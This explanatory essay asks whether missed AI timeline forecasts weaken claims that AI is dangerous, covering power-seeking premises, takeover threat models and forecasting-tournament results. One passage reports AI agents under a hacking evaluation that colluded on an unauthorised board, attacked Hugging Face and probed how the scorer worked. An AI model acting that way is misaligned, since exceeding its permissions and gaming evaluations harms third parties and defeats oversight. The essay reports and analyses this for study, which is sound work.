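# Why an AI timeline was missed, and what the miss says about AI danger

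## What a missed timeline is and what a claim about AI danger rests on

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Some people conclude from misses like this that today's forecasts must be too optimistic as well. Muehlhauser (2016) had encountered this view before he reviewed the history of AI predictions for the funder Open Philanthropy. Others extend the doubt to claims that AI is dangerous. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) compares the current alarm about AI to earlier prophecies of doom that did not come true.

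Whether that last step holds depends on what went wrong with the date, and on what the claim of danger rests on.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability or have a stated effect on the world. The forecaster may name one date or spread probability over many. People use the word for different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi lists several, including the arrival of a system with a particular ability, an impact in the physical world, and the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Years might separate these events, so nobody can check a date until the forecaster has said which event it is for.

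Good's forecast was an early miss, since the date passed without the event. Elon Musk's is a more recent example. When asked in May 2024 how long it would be until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever intellectual work people can), he answered "Next year". With a few weeks left in 2025, his forecast was 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025).

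In a late miss, events have overtaken the forecast date or are about to. Saying they are about to is itself a forecast, so late misses can be hard to score. In November 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers from about 2030 to 2027. The old date was a late miss if he is right now, but the new one will be an early miss if 2027 passes without such an AI. His group has also moved a forecast later. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, and anyone who dismissed the earlier dates that winter may have done so too soon.

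Forecasting a capability also differs from forecasting its effects. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable of doing any work a man can do, and people still quote the line as an example of hype. But Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected humans to keep an advantage in jobs that require flexibility in rough surroundings. His forecast for the labour market was therefore fairly modest, though his capability forecast was extreme. Hanania makes the same distinction about the present in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He thinks those who predicted very fast improvement in AI have been right, but the expected growth and job losses have yet to appear. Effects can also exceed a forecast. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that covers AI risk, describes a study of predictions that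 people with short timelines made at the start of 2025. On average, they got the test scores about right, but they expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach an annual rate of $16 billion, and it reached $30 billion.

A forecast that spreads probability over many outcomes can be wrong only by degrees. In August 2026 even the most aggressive forecast at the AI Futures Project gave a less than 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, then published estimates that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted as implying a 1.7-fold speedup. If they are right, the result doesn't refute a forecast of 4%, but it makes a rival forecast of 40% ten times more credible relative to it than before. A very wide forecast is unlikely to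 be wrong but is little help for planning, as when the AI pioneer John McCarthy guessed in 1977 that the work ahead would take "five to 500 years".

### The parts of a timeline

Many quantitative timelines are based on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. If researchers find a way to get the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles on the same chips. The forecaster projects effective compute forward and decides how much of it a given capability would take. The forecast date is the first year in which C × A reaches R, where C is computing power, A is algorithmic efficiency and R is the effective compute required.

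If computing power C and efficiency A grow by constant factors c and a each year, and the requirement is G times today's effective compute, the wait in years is log G divided by log (c × a). As an invented example, suppose the requirement is a million times today's effective compute, computing power grows fourfold a year, and efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and the wait is about five and a half years. A requirement ten times larger adds only eleven months, but if efficiency stops improving, the wait becomes ten years. On this arithmetic, a forecaster can be badly wrong about how much compute is needed and still get the date nearly right, while a mistake about a growth rate shifts the date much more.

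The growth rates may also change, because AI could take over part of the research that improves AI. Forecasters represent this as R&D uplift, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it.

R is the least certain of these numbers because nobody can measure what a system that doesn't exist will need, so forecasters use a stand-in. The Bio Anchors report of 2020 used comparisons with biology, chiefly the human brain. The AI Futures Project used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a set rate of success. The group wanted to predict when AI would reach what it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. But in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026)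 say they don't know what time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the programmers at AI companies.

All this gives a date for a capability. To predict when the capability will have an effect, the forecaster has to add a delay for deployment. Estimating that delay requires judging deployment friction, which is anything that holds up the use of an existing capability, such as regulation, liability, integration, cost or habit.

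The timeline also assumes a paradigm, the basic approach by which people build AI systems, such as hand-written rules or trained neural networks. The formula doesn't include the paradigm, but its growth rates describe progress within one paradigm and may not apply to another. One respondent quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, objected that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all". If the respondent is right, no amount of effective compute under that approach would be enough, so R has no finite value.

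A timeline can therefore be wrong about computing power, software progress, deployment or the paradigm. Computing power covers how much computing there will be, how efficiently algorithms use it and how much the capability needs. Software progress is how fast research improves the algorithms, with or without AI's help.

### How deep the mistake goes

Forecasts of software progress can be wrong for different reasons. The mildest is an input error, where one quantity was wrong but the rest of the forecast may be sound. For example, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the assumed doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 months for Daniel Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland.

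A method error is a mistake in how a forecast was built, such as leaving out a factor or choosing a poor proxy. According to 80,000 Hours, the first model behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, did not account for improvements getting harder to find as research goes on. Better numbers for the factors already in the model would not have fixed that omission.

A habit of judgement is a forecaster's tendency, such as overconfidence, that would affect other forecasts too. According to Fortune (2024), Musk's predictions are often premature, including those about self-driving cars, a flight to Mars and a pickup truck. Evidence of a habit has to come from outside the missed forecast, because a single date can be too early either because the forecaster misjudged one number or because they habitually predict too early.

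### Five claims about danger

"AI is dangerous" can mean several things, and people who believe one of them may dismiss the others. In the expert survey, one respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harms to society. Another thought the pressing problem was corporations using AI unethically. It helps to distinguish five claims.

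The loss-of-control claim says that highly capable AI may pursue aims its developers did not intend and resist correction. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the premises in a chain, each one conditional on those before it:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power (scientific research, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what having power over people would get them.
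2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in this way and do great harm, on the order of a trillion dollars' worth.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
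6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 5% that all the premises would hold by 2070, and a year later he raised the estimate to more than 10%. The third premise is the distinctive one, because the first two alone describe a useful and popular technology. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reduces the same worry to two claims: some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and some of those systems will seek power to achieve them.

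The rapid self-improvement claim says that AI doing AI research will speed up progress too much for people to keep pace. In 1959, Good predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to help design a better one, and *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI harms, credits him with drawing attention to the threat of losing control that way. The claim depends on AI being able to do all of AI research. 80,000 Hours notes that writing software is only part of that research, so other parts might hold it up even if code were free and instant. The claim also depends on each round of improvement speeding up research more than the loss of easy discoveries slows it down. Carlsmith puts less weight on this feedback loop than some earlier writers did, and his six premises don't mention it. A person can accept the loss-of-control claim and still doubt this one.

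The misuse claim is that AI will give people much greater power to do deliberate harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions the usual examples, cyberattacks and new biological weapons, in passing. In such cases the AI may do exactly what its user asks. The claim requires that AI adds substantially to what people who want to do harm could already do, that they can get access to it despite its developers' safeguards, and that defenders with the same tools do not cancel the gain.

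The displacement claim is that people will lose their jobs, influence or control over institutions as AI is widely adopted. Kulveit and colleagues, who give the fullest version, argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and people have less influence through what they buy. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to care what its citizens want. These pressures reinforce each other, because companies that gain from replacing people can spend the proceeds on changing policy and public opinion. None of this requires a plan or a sudden jump in AI capability. *Dimensional Characterization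 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a cruder version, in which capable AI comes into wide use and people lose their jobs and can no longer afford the basics.

The urgency claim is that too little time remains to prepare. It depends on one of the other four claims to establish what there is to prepare for, and it adds a comparison between the time until the danger arrives and the time preparation takes. Lifland and colleagues make this comparison explicitly. They call for an urgent pause or slowdown because they expect AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027 and think companies are not on track to make such a system safe by then. The time needed to prepare is a separate estimate from the AI timeline. 80,000 Hours calls two years "nowhere near enough" to prepare the world for such AI, and ten years uncomfortable. A policy can also lengthen the time until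 the danger arrives. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything) until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

### Where the dates are

Only the urgency claim has a date among its premises. This is easy to overlook because public statements usually mention the date and the danger together. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had put back his timeline for "AI doom", but the forecast he had moved was about when AI systems would be able to code on their own and so speed up their own development.

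Carlsmith estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2070, but he says his main arguments do not need the dangerous systems to appear in any particular period. He picked the year to keep in mind that he and many of his readers should live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. Removing it would change his percentage, since the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 is not the chance of one ever happening, but it would not change his reasons for expecting trouble from such systems. He does allow that timing affects how much people can learn from today's systems about the dangerous ones.

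A claim without a date may still share premises with a timeline. Carlsmith's first premise is that such systems will become possible and affordable, which is the event many timelines try to date. The rapid self-improvement claim depends on how much AI can speed up AI research, which is the R&D uplift in a forecaster's model. The misuse claim requires AI to reach some level of skill in biology or hacking. According to the critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual displacement assume that AI progress will continue without interruption.

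## The view that a miss counts against danger claims whatever its cause

People who hear that a forecast failed seldom find out why. The easiest response is to trust the forecaster less, about danger as well as dates, and there is some evidence that judging forecasters by their track records works. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a tournament in which the organisers tracked each forecaster's accuracy. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, such tracking can identify people and methods that do substantially better than the baselines. It doesn't require anyone to work out why a particular forecast failed. However, most questions about AI danger take decades to resolve, and the review describes extending the method to such questions as an open problem.

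Three people have cited missed forecasts as a reason to doubt warnings about AI, each with a different argument. The researcher Ben Garfinkel inferred a habit of judgement from one man's record. David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that the warnings rested on a premise that had turned out to be false. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the record of a whole group. Only Garfinkel's and Marcus's arguments apply whatever the cause of a miss, because Sacks's depends on one particular cause.

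### One man's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky has probably done more than anyone except the philosopher Nick Bostrom to develop and spread the worry that AI will escape human control. By 2022 he was saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) examined Yudkowsky's earlier predictions to judge how much weight other people should give that estimate.

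Two of the predictions had clearly failed. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010", and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. As Garfinkel understands it, this belief was a major reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first planned to build a well-behaved superintelligence in time to control nanotechnology. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought his own small team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

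Garfinkel adds some cases he admits are open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to set off a sudden leap in AI. In the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had important gaps. Later he emphasized a decision-theory argument about how any rational agent must behave, which critics have since said implies little or nothing about future AI systems.

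The nanotechnology case matters most to the argument because it was a warning of near-term extinction from a new technology, made with high confidence by a man few others agreed with. Garfinkel thinks the current warning about AI looks very similar. A miss like that comes much closer to testing someone's judgement about danger than a wrong guess about when computers will write good code.

Even so, Garfinkel concludes only that Yudkowsky's estimate deserves no more deference than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. He recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and he himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. He therefore gives a reason to discount Yudkowsky's testimony. Someone who fears AI because Yudkowsky does should fear it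 somewhat less after reading the post, but someone who has worked through Carlsmith's six premises and found them convincing has very little reason to change their mind.

Many readers objected to the post, and one complaint was that Garfinkel had selected the examples. He had acknowledged this, writing that a full survey "would surely give a more positive impression", and defended the selection because Yudkowsky already commands great respect and often draws attention to his own successes. He also put the chance that he would later want to correct something in the post at about 50%. A list of failures can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong when he sounds sure, so it can't establish that he is habitually overconfident, but it does support Garfinkel's milder description of his record as mixed.

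Others objected to the age of the examples. Yudkowsky was about 20 in 1999, and he has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. One commenter compared the exercise to digging up someone's old school essays. Garfinkel thinks 20 is not all that young, and points out that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he mostly explained why it had taken him so long to worry about AI, and did not discuss why he had been so sure about nanotechnology. That reply is fair for the nanotechnology forecast but works less well for the 2001 forecast, which was bad but hedged. Yudkowsky gave a fifteen-year range, and in the next sentence he called the date "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels".

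Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, disagreed with the method. He wrote that in new fields "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that most people with a clean record have one because they never made a large claim, so marking people down for their misses favours those who say little. He thought that the main use of deferring to someone is to decide which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been early and right about which ideas mattered. Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without their probabilities deserving unusual weight. His intended readers already took AI risk seriously, but they still had to decide whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%.

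Ngo did not defend the 99% and agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but he wanted to correct for that and still give Yudkowsky's view a good deal of weight. In his example, the value of a research organisation depends on a few claims that Yudkowsky thinks 90% likely and Ngo thinks 10% likely. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to 45% for overconfidence, then giving it 30% of the weight and Ngo's figure 70%, produces about 20%, double Ngo's own estimate. Another commenter replied that some decisions are far more sensitive to the probabilities used. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, then preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000, and funders should value that work accordingly. If the chance is below half, the same work loses less than half its value.

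Both sides of that exchange treat the record as a reason to lower the estimated probability of danger, but not to drop the claim. How far to lower it is a guess. Halving a near-certainty leaves about 50%, which is still at least ten times Garfinkel's own estimate.

### A premise that failed

In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the whole post and endorsed it in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*. Cowen had been pleased with OpenAI's newly released GPT-5, but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, including utopian ones.

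Sacks does not mention anyone's record. He says the warnings were "predicated on" a rapid take-off, in which the leading AI model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and soon become a superintelligence. He then lists what he saw in the market:

- The leading models had similar scores, and companies kept overtaking each other, which he thought should be impossible in a rapid take-off.
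- Models were specialising in different things, and five large American companies were competing at the frontier.
- Open-source models gave 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost.
- Models could not set their own objectives. People had to prompt them heavily and check the output, so he considered predictions of mass job loss as overhyped as AGI itself.

He allowed that "this could change", and it is worth seeing how much has.

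The leading companies are still close together. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 53 points each in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026). Later that month, Claude Opus 5.5 took the lead with 58, according to the company's page on that model. The best open models have also stayed close to the leaders. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points for its new model, SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026). That is about four-fifths of the leader's score, though a model that scores a fifth lower isn't necessarily a fifth less capable.

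The evidence on self-improvement gives Sacks less support. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to make those ratings and people supervised the work, so the figure may overstate Claude's role. A runaway would make AI capability scores rise sharply faster, and there is no sign of that yet. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in a September 2026 data insight that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

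Of Sacks's claims, the one about objectives has held up worst. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Sacks's claim about jobs has held up better so far, though *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

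Sacks was right about competition, and mostly still is. Whether that rules out the danger depends on which danger claim he means. A failed take-off would refute the claim that AI will rapidly improve itself. But the take-off was only supposed to begin once AI could do most of the work of AI research, and no company had such a system in August 2025. The close race at that time was therefore weak evidence about what would happen later. It is stronger evidence against older scenarios in which one team starts with almost nothing and pulls ahead.

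Whether a miss weakens the loss-of-control claim depends on the version of the claim. Garfinkel partly agrees with Sacks. He says presentations of the classic argument often began by establishing a fast take-off and built everything else on it, and he thinks the people making them were therefore too confident. He adds that there may be strong arguments that don't need this premise, and Carlsmith's is an attempt at one. The Hugging Face attack was a small case of AI systems pursuing aims their developers had not intended, which is the first half of the loss-of-control claim. It happened while progress was steady and several companies were level with each other, so it did not require a runaway leader.

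The misuse and displacement claims don't require a take-off, so whether a take-off forecast was right has no bearing on them. The same is true of a danger Sacks himself warned about. He thought the most likely bad outcome was "a marriage of corporate and state power" that used AI for government censorship, and he welcomed competition because it made this harder.

### A group's record

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus (2026) makes the broadest charge, arguing that the people who shouted loudest that AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but instead sped it up by advertising the companies' products and persuading governments that the technology was vital. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the predictions of the "doomer community" have been "nearly without exception, wrong". According to Mock, its members treat politics as stable and officials as rational, so they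 could not foresee what impulsive people in government would do with the technology. Marcus worries that nobody will listen when true AGI does arrive.

But Marcus thinks the danger is real. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and says that even 10 to 20 years would not be a lot of time. He rejects the short timeline, and with it the claim that the danger is urgent because it is two or three years away.

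Neither he nor Mock counts anything. To support "nearly without exception", someone would need a list of who belongs to the community and what each of them forecast, including the forecasts that came true. Also, every extinction forecast whose date has passed must have failed, because otherwise nobody would be here to check. Those failures do refute the particular dates, but survivors would see the same record however good or bad the forecasters were.

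The best-known attempt at a count is older and covers only timelines. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which they gave a 50% chance. He also marked each prediction as expert or non-expert.

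The experts often disagreed by fifty years. Of their 62 predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 predictions from non-experts. The distributions for the two groups looked almost identical. Armstrong and Sotala then plotted the 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s, and these looked much the same too. They concluded that newer predictions might well suffer from the same errors. They found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasters had named a date within five years of the end of their expected lifespan.

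They had expected poor results because studies of expertise find that people predict well when they get quick feedback on repeated, similar problems, and forecasters of human-level AI get neither.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015, last updated in 2020) says the finding that experts and non-experts make similar predictions "is in doubt" because of errors in the analysis. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, also doubts how much the finding would mean if it were correct, since lay people may simply repeat what experts tell them. It regards the similarity between old and new predictions as weak evidence. The disagreement among forecasts is still evidence of error, because if they differ by a century, many of them must be far off. AI Impacts also thinks public predictions tend to be too early, partly because people who are optimistic about a field are more likely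 to join it.

This supports the argument from a group's record less than it seems to. If nearly everyone predicts the date of human-level AI badly, a bad prediction does not distinguish people who worry about AI from people who don't. Armstrong and Sotala recommend much more uncertainty about any AI timeline, which means giving more weight to early dates as well as late ones. They also class the claim that AI systems will tend to behave dangerously as a different type of prediction from timelines, and their count does not cover that type.

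Recent forecasts have often underestimated AI progress, too. The 2026 review of forecasting describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) both underestimated progress on a set of competition mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey forecasts with results and found that the typical forecast was close on most tests. The clearest failure was on a test of hacking skill, where forecasters guessed 20 percentage points too low. Anyone who holds that a miss counts whatever its cause must also count these misses against people who were relaxed because they expected AI to improve slowly.

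### A test with many forecasters

All of this concerns one man or a loosely defined crowd. A better test would score many forecasters on the same questions and check whether the inaccurate ones hold particular views about danger. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, did roughly that. Its 169 participants were superforecasters or experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. They gave probabilities for near-term events and for catastrophes as far off as 2100.

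*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic about the long run, most of all about AI. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither side had changed the other's views much.

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that then happened:

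| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the group that worried more about AI was less wrong. That is the reverse of what Mock's remark suggests. But it is limited evidence, because all four results come from the same burst of progress in language models and are closer to one surprise than four. Experts on climate technology also expected faster change than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost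 $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters forecast $4.50 and the real price was $7.50. Experts may expect more from their own field, and in 2022 that happened to make the AI experts' forecasts more accurate.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the near-term questions with their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the less accurate participants were not consistently more or less alarmed than the more accurate ones.

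This result is some evidence against the view that misses reveal poor judgement about danger. If alarm came from a general habit of overestimating change, one would expect the alarmed forecasters to score worse, and in this sample they did not. But the evidence is limited, because thirty-eight questions are few for ranking people, and many of them concerned unlikely events or slow trends. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Scores like these contain a lot of luck, which pulls any real correlation towards zero.

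Even with more questions, the tournament could not have shown whether the long-run estimates are right, and nobody knows that yet. Two participants could score equally well on the near-term questions while one thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and the other thinks 20%. The tournament can't show which of them is closer to the truth. A strong correlation between near-term accuracy and long-run estimates would not have settled that either. If the best forecasters had all thought the risk was low, their agreement would be good evidence only if skill at three-year questions carries over to eighty-year ones, which no one has been able to check.

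The incentives differ too. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses the worry that nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting the end of the world, though he notes that the tournament's organisers tried to allow for this.

Near-term events may not change people's views of AI danger much, even once their outcomes are known. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger looked for questions whose answers would soon bring their views closer together. The two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. One of the best questions they found was expected to close that gap by about one point.

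The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk from those who forecast badly. This will test forecasting skill over a longer period, but it will still only compare forecasters' accuracy with their beliefs about risk.

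## The view that dates and danger are separate questions

Many people who think AI is dangerous say that a missed date does not affect their argument, because the argument never included one. On this view, a forecaster who expected AGI in 2025 was wrong about the timing but has no reason to worry less about what will happen when it does arrive.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, take this position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. They divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page of the supplement, lists the arrival date of dangerous AI as a hard call, and they do not claim to know it. They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939. He was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions, but he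 could not have told the government that a bomb would be ready to test in six years.

They think what happens after the arrival is easier to predict than its date. The book includes a story in which an AI wipes out humanity, but *Resources for Part II* explains that the story isn't a prediction. Each step may be plausible, but a particular chain of steps quickly becomes very unlikely as steps are added. They think the ending is more predictable than the route, "because many paths lead to the same destination". Similarly, someone who plays roulette every night will almost certainly lose money in the long run, though nobody can predict which night the money will run out.

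Roulette is an easy case because everyone knows the odds. Nobody has comparable odds for superhuman AI, so Yudkowsky and Soares still need separate arguments about how such systems would behave. Szilard is also a convenient example, because what he warned about turned out to be real. Yudkowsky's 1999 warning about nanotechnology had the same form, with an outcome (extinction by default) and a date (2010). The date was wrong, and the claim about the outcome remains untested because nobody has built the technology. If a missed date can't count against the AI claim, it can't count against the nanotechnology claim either.

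In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the wait for superintelligence might be another ten years, or that a breakthrough might come tomorrow, and that "nobody knows right now". Some readers still think they gave a date. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes both their book and AI 2027 as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade.

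### The argument step by step

The reasoning applies most directly to the loss-of-control claim:

1. The claim is conditional. If people build and deploy AI with certain abilities, some of those systems will probably seek power, and people will be unable to stop them.
2. If the date in a timeline passes and nobody has built such systems, the forecast was wrong, but the condition in step 1 has not been met.
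3. Nobody has yet seen what such systems would do, so the conditional claim is as credible as it was before.

Other writers also tie the danger to what AI can do. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the AI of its time as no major source of existential risk, because it lacked the general abilities needed to transform the world, and places the risk in future systems that might have them. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that AI will at some point exceed human intelligence, but he names no year. Pinker, a psychologist, had objected that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be increased indefinitely, and that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. If Pinker is right, his objection weakens Alexander's argument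 regardless of when GPT-9 comes out.

A missed date can lower the estimated risk of a catastrophe by a given year without changing how dangerous the AI would be if it arrived. Let p be the probability that dangerous AI arrives by some year, and q the probability that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Ignoring any lag between the two, the risk of a catastrophe by that year is p × q. In an invented example, q is 20% and a forecaster lowers p for 2040 from 80% to 40%. The risk by 2040 falls from 16% to 8%, while q stays at 20%.

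Anyone who gives a risk for a particular period is making a claim about dates as well as danger. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade". Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable", according to Prospect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. If no such disaster happens in that time, his estimate should lose some credibility, though how much depends on what he meant by "reasonable".

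### What people said when the dates slipped

Many timelines moved later in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people who had expected a big step towards AGI, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". For MIT Technology Review, the journalist Garrison Lovely then interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most said their timelines to dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the past year. But Lovely reports in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, on his site Obsolete, that the group, which included Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, still believed AGI was possible and extremely dangerous.

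Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote a book on controlling AI, told Lovely that the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said the recent delay was small compared with the change in the other direction. People had long expected AGI to be many decades away, and now most predictions ranged from a few years to 20. She thought that even if AGI were possible within 30 years, many people should be working on it. Hinton thought the biggest change of the last few years was that people who were hard to dismiss, such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, were now calling AI dangerous. Kokotajlo complained that AI policy seemed to be getting worse.

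The interviews fit the view that dates and danger are separate questions, but they are weak evidence for it. People seldom abandon a cause they have worked on for years, so most of these 20 people would probably have stood by their cause even if their arguments had depended on the date.

Kokotajlo's case is more informative because his dates moved in both directions. In January, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reported that he and his colleagues now expected autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence in about 2034. He thought the delay gave people a short time to act, but that the problem of making advanced AI act reliably in humanity's interests remained unsolved. By November he expected the intelligence explosion in 2027 after all, and Mother Jones quotes him as "scared, sad, and angry". He thought the problem was unsolved throughout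 the year, but his alarm seems to have risen when his forecast moved earlier. That makes sense if whether AI is dangerous is a separate question from how urgent the danger is.

### A study of people who disagreed

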